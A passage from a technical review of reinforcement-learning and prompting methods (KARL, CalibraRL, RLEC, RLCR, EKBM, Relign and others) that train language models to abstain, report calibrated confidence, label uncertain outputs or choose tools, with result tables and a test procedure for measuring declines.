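which is true above about 20%. That corresponds to a penalty of only 0.25 for a wrong answer. The threshold rises if some of the other responses are abstentions, and if all seven are, abstaining always pays at least as well as answering. KARL's reward alone therefore doesn't remove the risk of collapse.

KARL deals with this by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a group with only abstentions and wrong answers has no effect on training. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

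The first stage seems to matter more than the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward from the start, the model got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to TruthRL's 34.9% and 11.5%. This makes sense because in a group without right answers, GRPO's rescaling gives abstentions the same advantage under both rewards. Using the plain reward for the whole first stage also failed. The model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstentions back because there were none left to reward.

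After the first stage alone, the model got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. The second stage lowered these figures to 42.7% and 16.7%. In net terms, 35% of the new abstentions replaced right answers, compared with 62% if the model had withheld answers at random.

### The best method depends on the cost of an error

Gao and colleagues compared KARL with earlier methods, all applied to Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions. Their version of RLKF uses DPO. The last two columns show scores per 100 questions at fixed penalties.

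| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | −20.0 | −140.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| RLKF, DPO version | 28.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% | −11.9 | −93.1 |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
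| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

On NaturalQuestions, the model that never abstains scores higher than both KARL and TruthRL when λ is below 0.5, meaning the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the reward for a right one. KARL leads at λ = 1, and TruthRL draws level with it at λ = 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%. TruthRL then has the highest score up to about λ = 3, where KARL already does worse than declining every question. Above that, all three score worse than a model that declines everything.

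Gao and colleagues ranked the methods by Xu and colleagues' reliability score, which is 66.8 for KARL and 59.8 for TruthRL. KARL's lead is much larger with Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, at 51.3 to 26.0. But TruthRL declined 83.0% of the questions with that model, and once a model refuses more than half the questions, replacing wrong answers with refusals lowers its reliability score. When measured by right answers minus wrong answers, TruthRL is ahead with Qwen, 6.8 to 2.1.

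The evidence for KARL is stronger on unfamiliar subjects. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the Llama model trained with KARL got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, while TruthRL got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong. KARL therefore scores higher there if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 3.4 times the credit for a right one. The methods that rely on labels made in advance transferred poorly. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, R-Tuning declined 87.8% of the questions, and RLKF raised the share of wrong answers from 18.0% to 39.9%.

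#### A graded reward for models that read documents

KARL's reward for abstaining flips from +1 to −1 as soon as one response in the group is right. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this change gradual, for models that answer from retrieved passages. It uses the numbers of right and wrong answers in a group to calculate the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. An abstention earns that probability minus 0.5. With one right answer and five wrong ones, the probability is 0.94 and an abstention earns 0.44. With three of each, it earns 0, and with five right and one wrong, it earns −0.44.

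CalibraRL also varies the reward for answering with the model's confidence *c*, which is the average probability of the response's tokens. It subtracts 0.5 × (*c* − 1)² from the reward for a right answer and 0.5 × *c*² from the reward for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −1.41, while one given with 30% confidence earns −1.05.

On three question sets with Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL raised average selective accuracy from TruthRL's 64.6% to 68.7%. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was nearly the same, at 21.8 for CalibraRL and 21.9 for TruthRL. The published scores imply that CalibraRL got 36.0% right and 14.2% wrong, and TruthRL 42.2% and 20.3%, so CalibraRL gave about one fewer right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. CalibraRL therefore suits users who penalize a wrong answer more than they reward a right one, and TruthRL suits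 those who penalize it less. With Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL led on both selective accuracy and right minus wrong, the latter by 20.9 to 15.4. Removing either of the two changes lowered Llama's selective accuracy by less than two points, so either one alone provides most of the gain.

### Training one model for every confidence target

All these methods fix the penalty during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that leading models almost never abstained on maths, medical and science questions, even when told in the prompt that errors carried severe penalties. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. They trained a separate model for each value of λ. When one model abstains, a system can pass the question to a model trained with a different λ, or ask the same model again.

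A single model that adjusted to a confidence target in the prompt would be more convenient. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a target *p* at random between 0 and 1, wrote it into the prompt, and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p*/(1 − *p*) for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above *p*.

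On problems from AIME, a hard school maths competition, the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it declined too many problems even when the target was zero. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk tolerance.

#### How GRPO removes the penalty

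In October 2026, He et al. traced the failure mainly to a step in which GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, after subtracting their average. An example is a group of eight responses, two right and six wrong, first with a target of 50% and then 90%.

| Target | Reward, right | Reward, wrong | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
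| 50% | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | −6.5 | 4.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The penalty is nine times as large in the second row, but the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards, so the advantages are the same. In general, if a share ρ of the group earns the higher of two rewards, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the values of the two rewards.

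The same thing happens if abstentions replace the two right answers. Such a group should push the model much harder towards abstaining at a target of 90% than at 50%, but the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58 at both targets. Without the division, each abstention would get +0.75 at 50% and +6.75 at 90%.

Only groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the penalty. These groups may explain why changing the abstention reward still had an effect in TruthRL, where each model had one fixed reward. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 didn't solve the problem.

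#### The fix and its results

RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Without it, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few wrong answers at high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − *p*)ᵇ. This scales the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same amount, so the best decision on each question doesn't change. At a target of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 with *b* = 0 and 0.9 with *b* = 1.

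When He and colleagues kept *b* at 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. When they kept it at 1, training was stable, but the model treated all targets nearly alike. RLEC raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to distinguish the targets first and its abstention rate stabilizes later.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 30,000 maths and reading questions with targets of up to 90%, and tested it on eight question sets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. In their own runs of Explicit Risk Thresholding and TruthRL, changing the target had hardly any effect.

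RLEC gets a model to respond to the target, but 81% is still well short of 90%. It also did much worse on some subjects than on others. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks obscure factual questions, the 4B model missed its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, for a selective accuracy of roughly 8%. It would have scored higher by declining every question. Apparently, the model can learn to decline more often without learning which of its recalled answers are wrong.

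Control was much finer on AIME problems. He et al. varied the target in steps of one percentage point, and abstention rose steadily with the target, even between 90% and 95%, which was beyond the range used in training. At low targets, the model mostly withheld wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones.

### Reporting a confidence number instead

Another way to serve users with different needs is to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. A separate program then withholds the answer if the number is below the user's target. Damani's group introduced a reward for this, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

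*y* − (*c* − *y*)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong answer loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the gain is 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. For an answer with confidence *c* and probability *q* of being right, the average reward is 2*cq* − *c*², which is highest when *c* = *q*. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by being right as often as it can and stating its true chance of being right.

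Wu and colleagues turned to this approach after Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, and derived the same formula in a different way. They rescaled the reward for following a target to stay between −1 and 1, then averaged it over all targets from 0 to 1. Training on the stated confidence therefore covers every target at once, without drawing a random one for each question.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and tested it on 100 very hard problems. After training, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, up from 72%. The figure for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, was 71%. The trained model's accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

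Wu and colleagues say that their small model judges its own uncertainty better than much larger models do. This is true of the ranking, but GPT-5's answers are still more reliable. They averaged the ratio of right to wrong answers over all targets and compared it with the ratio when the model answers everything. Withholding uncertain answers multiplied the ratio by 2.2 for the small model and by 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 starts with 2.1 right answers for each wrong one and the small model with 0.65, so GPT-5 still ends with the higher ratio, about 2.6 against 1.5.

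The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the small model ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%. But its stated confidence was still off by about 46 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 for GPT-5. Wu and colleagues present calibration as a skill models can learn separately from knowledge. The results support this for ranking answers by confidence, but a user who sets a target also needs accurate confidence values.

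Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence score taken from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. They used the critic's prediction at the end of a response as the score, so the model did not have to state one. This was the best-calibrated method on the hard maths problems, with an average error of 6 points compared with 18 for stated confidence, but its error on SimpleQA was 67 points.

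#### Confidence for each step of a solution

A long solution can have one doubtful step among many sound ones, so Wu and colleagues trained a version of the model that gives a confidence for each step. Only the final answer had a known correct value, so they combined the step confidences into one number and applied the same reward to it. Taking the lowest confidence worked better than multiplying them all. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even though the individual numbers are too high. Taking the lowest encourages the model to give the weakest step a low confidence. With this method, correct steps had higher confidence than wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% for multiplication and 62% before training.

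#### A target in the prompt or a number in the output

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR. They scored each answer at ten accuracy targets *p*, giving 1 − *p* for a right answer, −*p* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With the 4B model, RLCR averaged 0.235 and RLEC 0.214, although RLEC kept closer to the accuracy users asked for. With a 30B model, RLEC scored higher, at 0.261 against 0.236, and again kept closer to the requested accuracy.

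These differences are small, so practical considerations may decide which method to use. A stated confidence lets a user see the answer and change the cut-off afterwards without running the model again. But the RLCR model only stated confidence in steps of 10 percentage points, so a cut-off of 85% gives the same results as one of 90%. RLEC can follow finer targets, but it needs a new response for each one.

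### Training the order of the answers

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is the wrong goal for a system that only has to choose which answers to show. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing among answers because it never varies. If a model instead reports 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, yet a cut-off between those numbers perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

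Their method pools 1,536 responses to many questions and ranks them from least to most confident, based on stated confidence. Each response gets a weight that increases with its rank, which is added as a reward if the response is right and subtracted as a penalty if it is wrong. With four responses, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake would be about eight times as large for the most confident response as for the least confident.

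They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. When the model answered only the 10% of questions it was most confident about, it got 66.0% of them right, compared with 53.5% for RLCR and 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its calibration error was 24 points, against 5 for RLCR, so its confidence scores ranked answers better but matched its actual accuracy less closely. A user therefore can't get 75% accuracy by setting the confidence cut-off at 0.75, and a developer has to find the right cut-off by testing the model on questions with known answers.

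Luo and colleagues did this for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75%. Their model answered only 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions and got 78.9% of those right, which works out to 30 out of 38. The RLCR model answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right, or 13 out of 18. It missed the target, but one more right answer would have put it above. These results are stronger evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model is unsuited to this exam than that one training method beats the other.

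### Changing only the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can use I-CALM, the prompt from Zong and colleagues that states payoffs, asks for a confidence score and lists principles of honest speech. Simply allowing a model to say "I don't know" gave erratic results on PopQA's questions about obscure facts. Without the rest of I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% of the questions, about half as many as with the full prompt, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, compared with 44.7% with the full prompt.

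A simpler alternative is to collect an answer and a confidence score for every question and show only the answers with the highest scores. Zong and colleagues compared this method with I-CALM at equal coverage. For GPT-5 mini, the simpler method was better, with 32.3% of the shown answers wrong compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. For Llama 3 8B, I-CALM was better, with 51.5% wrong compared with 57.1% for the simpler method.

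Without the payoffs in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it became too cautious and answered only 25%. Removing the principles raised coverage to 68% and the share of wrong answers to 42%.

GPT-5 mini did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. With 0.4 points for abstaining, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. The model still answered many questions, though it should have declined them all, because even an answer sure to be correct would have earned far less than "I don't know".

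## Labelling answers as sure or unsure

The methods so far give the user either an answer or nothing. That suits a question about a single fact, but many tasks require several facts, and a model may be able to give most of them correctly. *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory as RLKF, introduces explicit knowledge boundary modelling (EKBM). The model answers as fully as it can and labels each part of its answer "sure" or "unsure". The system uses the sure parts at once and passes the unsure ones to a second, slower model.

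### Why partial answers matter

The experiments use dialogue state tracking, in which a model reads a conversation with a booking service and fills in a form with what the customer wants. Each field of the form is a slot. Suppose a customer asks for a cheap hotel in the centre with parking, for two people and three nights from Friday. The correct form has six slots, and an invented model fills it in like this:

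| Slot | Correct value | Model's value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | centre | centre | sure |
| Price | cheap | cheap | sure |
| Nights | 3 | 3 | sure |
| Parking | yes | yes | unsure |
| People | 2 | 3 | unsure |
| Day | Friday | missing | none |
| Hotel type | not requested | guesthouse | sure |

A system that could only accept or refuse the whole form would either make a wrong booking or discard four correct values. The problem gets worse as forms get longer. If a model gets each slot right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it fills in a six-slot form correctly only 53% of the time. With labels, the system can keep the area, price and nights and ask the customer how many people are coming.

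Researchers score this task in two ways. Slot-F1 scores the slots separately, while joint goal accuracy counts a form as right only if every value is correct and none is missing.

### Ranking and scoring the labels

Zheng and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes for a prediction, from best to worst:

1. right and sure
2. right and unsure
3. wrong and unsure
4. wrong and sure

RLKF ranked a refusal between a right and a wrong answer. Here, right and wrong answers labelled "unsure" take the refusal's place, because a right answer is still useful when the model doubts it, and the label warns the user when the answer is wrong. As with RLKF, the ranking alone doesn't determine how confident the model should be before it chooses "sure".

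To turn the ranking into a number, Zheng and colleagues adapt the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions that are right) with recall (the share of correct slots that the model found). Let *S*₊ and *S*₋ be the numbers of right and wrong sure predictions, *U*₊ and *U*₋ the same for unsure ones, and *M* the number of correct slots the model missed. Then

precision = (*S*₊ + α₁*U*₊) / (*S*₊ + *S*₋ + α₁(*U*₊ + *U*₋)),

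recall = (*S*₊ + α₂*U*₊) / (*S*₊ + *U*₊ + *M*),

Weighted-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weights α₁ and α₂ lie between 0 and 1. A higher α₁ penalizes errors among the unsure predictions more heavily, and a higher α₂ gives more credit for finding a slot without being sure of it. For recall, an unsure prediction counts as right even if only partly right, since the second model could correct it.

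Quality-F1 sets both weights to 0.5 and is the main measure of how well the model labels its predictions. Optimal-F1 sets α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1, which gives the score the system could reach if the second model made no mistakes.

In the hotel example, three sure predictions are right and one is wrong. For precision, one unsure prediction is right and one is wrong. For recall, "people = 3" also counts, because the slot is right and only the value needs correcting. The model therefore missed only the day.

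- Quality-F1 has a precision of 3.5/5 = 0.70 and a recall of 4/6 = 0.67, which gives 0.68.
- Optimal-F1 has a precision of 3/4 = 0.75 and a recall of 5/6 = 0.83, which gives 0.79.

The next table keeps the model's values and changes only the labels.

| Labels | Quality-F1 | Optimal-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All sure | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| As in the example | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Right values sure, wrong values unsure | 0.77 | 0.91 |
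| All unsure | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Labelling everything unsure gets the same Optimal-F1 as labelling everything perfectly. Precision is then 0/0, which the table counts as 1, but a model that marked only "area = centre" as sure would also score 0.91 without that assumption. Similarly, in the experiments on SGD, one of the three test sets, a baseline that relied on agreement among ten samples marked 96.8% of Llama 3 8B's predictions unsure. It had the highest Optimal-F1 of the methods without training, 42.8, but its Quality-F1 was 16.6, compared with 25.1 for the same model with no labels.

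Quality-F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a model for being sure too easily. Suppose a prediction has probability *q* of being right, and ignore the credit for partly right values. With both weights at 0.5, the score *F* equals 2*A*/(*B* + *G*), where *A* is the numerator of precision and recall, *B* is the denominator of precision, and *G* is the number of slots in the correct form. Changing the label from unsure to sure adds *q*/2 to *A* on average and 1/2 to *B*, which raises the score when

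*q* > *F*/2.

For a model that scores 0.80, the threshold is 40%, so marking a value sure can raise its score even when the value is more likely wrong than right. Zheng and colleagues want sure predictions to be almost perfectly accurate, and Quality-F1 alone does not encourage that. A developer who knows how much a wrong booking costs would do better to apply a fixed penalty for each wrong value marked sure.

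### Training the model to label its predictions

The training has two stages. In the first, the developer runs the model on 1,000 training dialogues and compares its output with the correct forms. The developer labels correct predictions "sure" and incorrect ones "unsure", then fine-tunes the model on its own labelled output. Zheng and colleagues draw one sample per dialogue by default. Drawing more samples and requiring all of them to be correct, as in Cheng and colleagues' strict rule, makes the model more cautious.

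They leave the wrong values uncorrected so that training teaches the model about its own ability and as little as possible about the task. But this also trains the model to repeat its mistakes. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a similar method. The model writes an answer followed by a special token for "confident" or "unconfident". When the answer is wrong, training adjusts only the probability of that token. The relative probability of the two tokens also gives a continuous confidence score, so a developer can move the cut-off after training. When Chuang and colleagues used this score to decide which questions a small model should pass to Llama 3 70B, it worked better than four other confidence measures on four question sets.

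EKBM's second stage uses DPO on 2,000 samples. The model produces several labelled forms for the same dialogue, and Weighted-F1 determines which is preferred. Zheng and colleagues got the best results with α₁ = 0.25 and α₂ = 0.75, which favour caution more than Quality-F1 does. By the same reasoning as before, if precision and recall are about equal and few predictions are unsure, labelling a prediction "sure" raises the score when its probability of being correct is above roughly three quarters of the current score. At a score of 0.90, the threshold is 68%, compared with 45% under Quality-F1.

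The preference pairs can come from the original model, with both kinds of training done together, or from the model after fine-tuning. The first version marked more predictions unsure in five of the six comparisons across two models and three test sets. With Llama 3 8B on MultiWOZ, it had a higher Optimal-F1 (92.8 against 91.8) but a lower joint goal accuracy after refinement (54.3% against 56.3%). The second model also makes mistakes, so sending it more predictions doesn't always help. The results below are for the version that takes its pairs from the fine-tuned model.

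#### Refining the unsure predictions

The refinement model is another copy of Llama 3 8B, trained separately for each test set on 5,000 examples. It reads the dialogue again, reasons about one unsure prediction at a time, and keeps, corrects or removes it. GPT-4o was given the right answers and wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

In the hotel example, this model could keep "parking = yes" and change the number of people from three to two. It could not add the missing day because none of its three actions creates a slot. It would also not receive "guesthouse", because the first model marked that value as sure. The form would still be wrong under joint goal accuracy, but it would have fewer errors.

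A general-purpose model can also do the refining. Zheng and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model nearly matched GPT-4o at it, while an 8-billion-parameter one did much worse. Their own small model benefited substantially from training on the task, in part because it learned each dataset's conventions for filling in the form. In one training example, a customer asks for a train after 7:00 and accepts one at 7:59. The expected refinement changes the departure time from "7:59" to "07:00" because the dataset records the customer's original request, although a sensible reader could easily have kept 7:59.

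### Results

Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on MultiWOZ 2.4, SGD, and the English part of BiTOD, which are datasets of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels. The untrained baseline did not label its predictions as sure or unsure, so the refinement model checked all of them.

| Test set | Untrained: joint goal accuracy | EKBM: joint goal accuracy | EKBM: marked unsure | EKBM: sure predictions that were right |
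|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 36.0% | 56.3% | 27.7% | 93.6% |
| BiTOD | 36.5% | 65.0% | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| SGD | 13.6% | 28.1% | 40.7% | 82.3% |

EKBM filled in far more forms entirely correctly and sent far fewer predictions for refinement. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, joint goal accuracy was similar, at 53.2%, 63.6% and 28.5%.

The labels are less dependable than the first two rows might suggest. If each sure prediction has a 93.6% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that six are all correct is only 67%. On SGD, more than one in six sure predictions was wrong, even though the model had marked two fifths of its output unsure. A booking service would still have reason to ask the customer to confirm the details.

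The untrained Llama did poorly when asked to label its own predictions. On MultiWOZ, it marked 87.3% of them unsure, and 86.0% of the rest were right. Joint goal accuracy was 36.7%, almost the same as without labels.

### Learning the task or the boundary

Much of the gain in joint goal accuracy seems to come from the model getting better at filling in forms, so a higher score doesn't show that it has learned where its knowledge ends. On SGD, the untrained Llama found 28.7% of the correct slots and the trained model found 83.5%, counting sure and unsure predictions together. Better labelling can't explain this increase, because labels don't add slots that a model fails to predict. Credit for partly right values doesn't explain it either, since the agreement baseline marked nearly everything unsure and reached only 41.1%.

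The model could learn the task from training even without corrected errors. The correct values in the training data still show it which slots a dataset uses and how to write them, and the DPO pairs favour forms with more correct slots.

A better test starts with a model already trained on the task. Zheng and colleagues first trained Llama in the ordinary way on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, then applied EKBM. The table shows joint goal accuracy after refinement. Under "token probability", a prediction counted as unsure if its average token probability was below 0.8.

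| Base model | Method | MultiWOZ | BiTOD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No labels, all refined | 36.0% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| | Token probability | 24.2% | 24.9% | 9.6% |
| | EKBM | 56.3% | 65.0% | 28.1% |
| 1,000 examples | No labels, all refined | 42.7% | 70.9% | 38.1% |
| | Token probability | 45.4% | 72.7% | 39.5% |
| | EKBM | 59.1% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| 10,000 examples | No labels, all refined | 63.2% | 80.8% | 44.0% |
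| | Token probability | 67.4% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| | EKBM | 71.5% | 82.7% | 45.4% |

With stronger base models, EKBM's lead over the unlabelled model shrinks from 20.3 points to 8.3 on MultiWOZ, from 28.5 to 1.9 on BiTOD, and from 14.6 to 1.5 on SGD. This is partly because stronger models make fewer mistakes, but EKBM also fixes a smaller share of them. On BiTOD, it removed 45% of the faulty forms with the original Llama but only 10% with the strongest base model. On MultiWOZ, the share fell less, from 32% to 23%.

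On BiTOD and SGD, ordinary training on 1,000 examples without sure/unsure labels did better than applying EKBM to the untrained model, so most of the original gain there seems to come from learning the task. MultiWOZ gives stronger evidence that the labels themselves help. EKBM with the original Llama scored higher than ordinary training on 1,000 examples, and with the strongest model EKBM still led token probability by 4.1 points. Even this lead may include some extra task learning, since EKBM adds a further round of training. Separating the two effects would require giving the comparison model the same amount of additional training on the same dialogues.

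EKBM still had the highest joint goal accuracy in every column at every level of training. A developer with correct forms to train on should therefore teach the task first and then add the labels. A confidence score that takes little compute, such as token probability, may be enough if the model already does the task well.

### Asking the user or changing tools

A language model that can operate other programs, called tools, has further alternatives to guessing. If a customer hasn't given a date, a model may invent one in order to call a hotel-booking tool, which does more damage than making up a sentence. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a tool hallucination. The term also covers choosing an unsuitable tool, repeating a call for no reason and writing a call in the wrong format.

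Their method, Relign, lets the model ask the user for information or look for another tool instead of making a call. It ranks a correct call above either of these actions, and both above a hallucinated call. The researchers start with 10,000 tasks. They leave 4,000 unchanged, replace the tools in 3,000 so that the model should look for another, and hide necessary details in 3,000 so that it should ask. After fine-tuning on these, the model attempts tasks ten times at each step, GPT-4o sorts the attempts into the three categories, and the researchers train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

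The test has 958 tasks, of which 610 are unsolvable because of hidden details or unsuitable tools. The table shows overall results for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained on 5,000 tool-calling examples. The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks completed minus the share whose result depended on a hallucinated call.

| Model | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
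| Llama, before Relign | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 23.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama, DPO only | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Llama, Relign | 14.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 74.8% |

DPO alone had little effect. As with abstention, this is probably because a model that rarely asks the user questions produces few examples of asking to include in the preference pairs.

GPT-4o both sorted the attempts used for training and graded the test, so Relign may have learned partly to match GPT-4o's judgments. A human check found those judgments correct 92.7% of the time. The improvement was smaller on APIBench, a set of tool-calling tasks outside the training data. For one group of tasks, with the right tool descriptions supplied, Relign lowered the hallucination rate from 9.3% to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.5%.

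Xu and colleagues also score each task with points. Success earns 20, a hallucinated result loses 10, and each unnecessary call loses 1, up to a total of 10. If we ignore unnecessary calls, the penalty is half the reward (λ = 0.5), so a model would gain on average by acting whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. That threshold seems too low for tools that edit databases or control robots, two of the uses the paper mentions.

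### Deciding when a tool is worth its cost

Sometimes the model could answer unaided but a tool would be more reliable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, measure this trade-off with

utility = accuracy − α × tool rate,

where the tool rate is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool and α is the cost of a call. They set α to 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that serves as a tool for hard maths problems.

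Here the model can call a tool instead of abstaining. If the tool leads to a right answer with probability *a*, calling it earns *a* − α on average, so the model should answer unaided when its own chance *q* of being right is higher than that. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.0% of arithmetic questions right when it always used the calculator, 95.8% of TriviaQA questions right with search, and 96.2% of maths problems right with DeepSeek-R1. If these rates were the same for every question, the thresholds for *q* would be 79%, 56% and 36%. The threshold is lowest for DeepSeek-R1 because its α is the largest, so Llama should answer some maths problems unaided even when it is more likely than not to get them wrong.

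The researchers estimate *q* by sampling and train the model in one of two ways. In the implicit version, the model learns to answer questions with *q* above a cut-off and call the tool for the rest, so a separate model must be trained for each value of α. In the explicit version, the model gives an answer with a confidence score, and a developer can change the cut-off later. The table gives Llama's utility, with the tool rate in brackets.

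| Method | Calculator | Search | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 63.0 (0%) | 62.5 (0%) | 51.4 (0%) |
| Always use the tool | 79.0 (100%) | 55.8 (100%) | 36.2 (100%) |
| Let the untrained model choose | 75.3 (75.0%) | 58.3 (78.0%) | 43.0 (50.1%) |
| Agreement among samples | 72.8 (22.4%) | 69.0 (45.7%) | 54.6 (28.5%) |
| Implicit training | 87.7 (45.2%) | 74.2 (42.3%) | 59.8 (55.5%) |
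| Explicit training | 86.5 (33.8%) | 71.0 (29.7%) | 58.1 (35.6%) |

When the untrained model chose for itself whether to call a tool, it did worse than a fixed policy in all three cases. It called tools about equally often on easy and hard questions, whereas the implicitly trained model called them less often as questions got easier. With Qwen2.5-7B, explicit training had higher utility than implicit training on all three tasks, so neither version is generally better. The gain was small on the maths problems, where Qwen was already strong. Explicit training scored 77.4 on these, compared with 74.9 for never using the tool.

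Both trained rows use labels based on known answers. When Xu and colleagues based the labels on agreement among samples instead, implicit training scored only 73.9, 67.0 and 53.6, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's samples can agree and still be wrong. *KBM*, a method from another group, uses a separate knowledge boundary model to decide when a language model needs to search.

The utility score gives a wrong unaided answer zero, so it penalizes only tool use. *RAS* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech recognition score inspired by it, which also subtracts a penalty from a measure of usefulness, but the penalty is for errors and gaps in the transcript.

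## Testing whether a model declines the right questions

A model that declines a third of the questions in a test might be declining the ones it would have got wrong, or it might be declining at random. To tell which, a tester has to find out how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

### A test procedure

1. Mix questions that have known answers with questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Where possible, write them in matched pairs, so that the topic and wording don't reveal which is which.
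2. Let the model answer or decline, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each kind of question.
3. Ask the declined questions again, this time telling the model that it must answer.
4. Vary how cautious the model is, and plot selective accuracy against coverage.
5. Repeat the whole test on a subject that was absent from training.

Suppose an invented model takes a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of which have no answer.

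| Question | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an answer, and the model gets it right | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| Has an answer, and the model gets it wrong | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| Has no answer | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The 60 and the 140 come from the second pass, in which the model had to answer. Coverage is 65% and selective accuracy is 480/650, or 74%. The model declined 290 of the 460 questions it should have declined, or 63%. It also declined 60 of the 540 questions it could answer correctly, an over-refusal rate of 11%. Without the second pass, a tester would know only that the model declined 200 answerable questions, and might count all of them as mistakes.

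Kalai and colleagues came close to running a second pass when they told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA. Their results imply that the model had missed about a quarter of the right answers it could have given by declining, but that it would have answered fewer than one in ten of the declined questions correctly.

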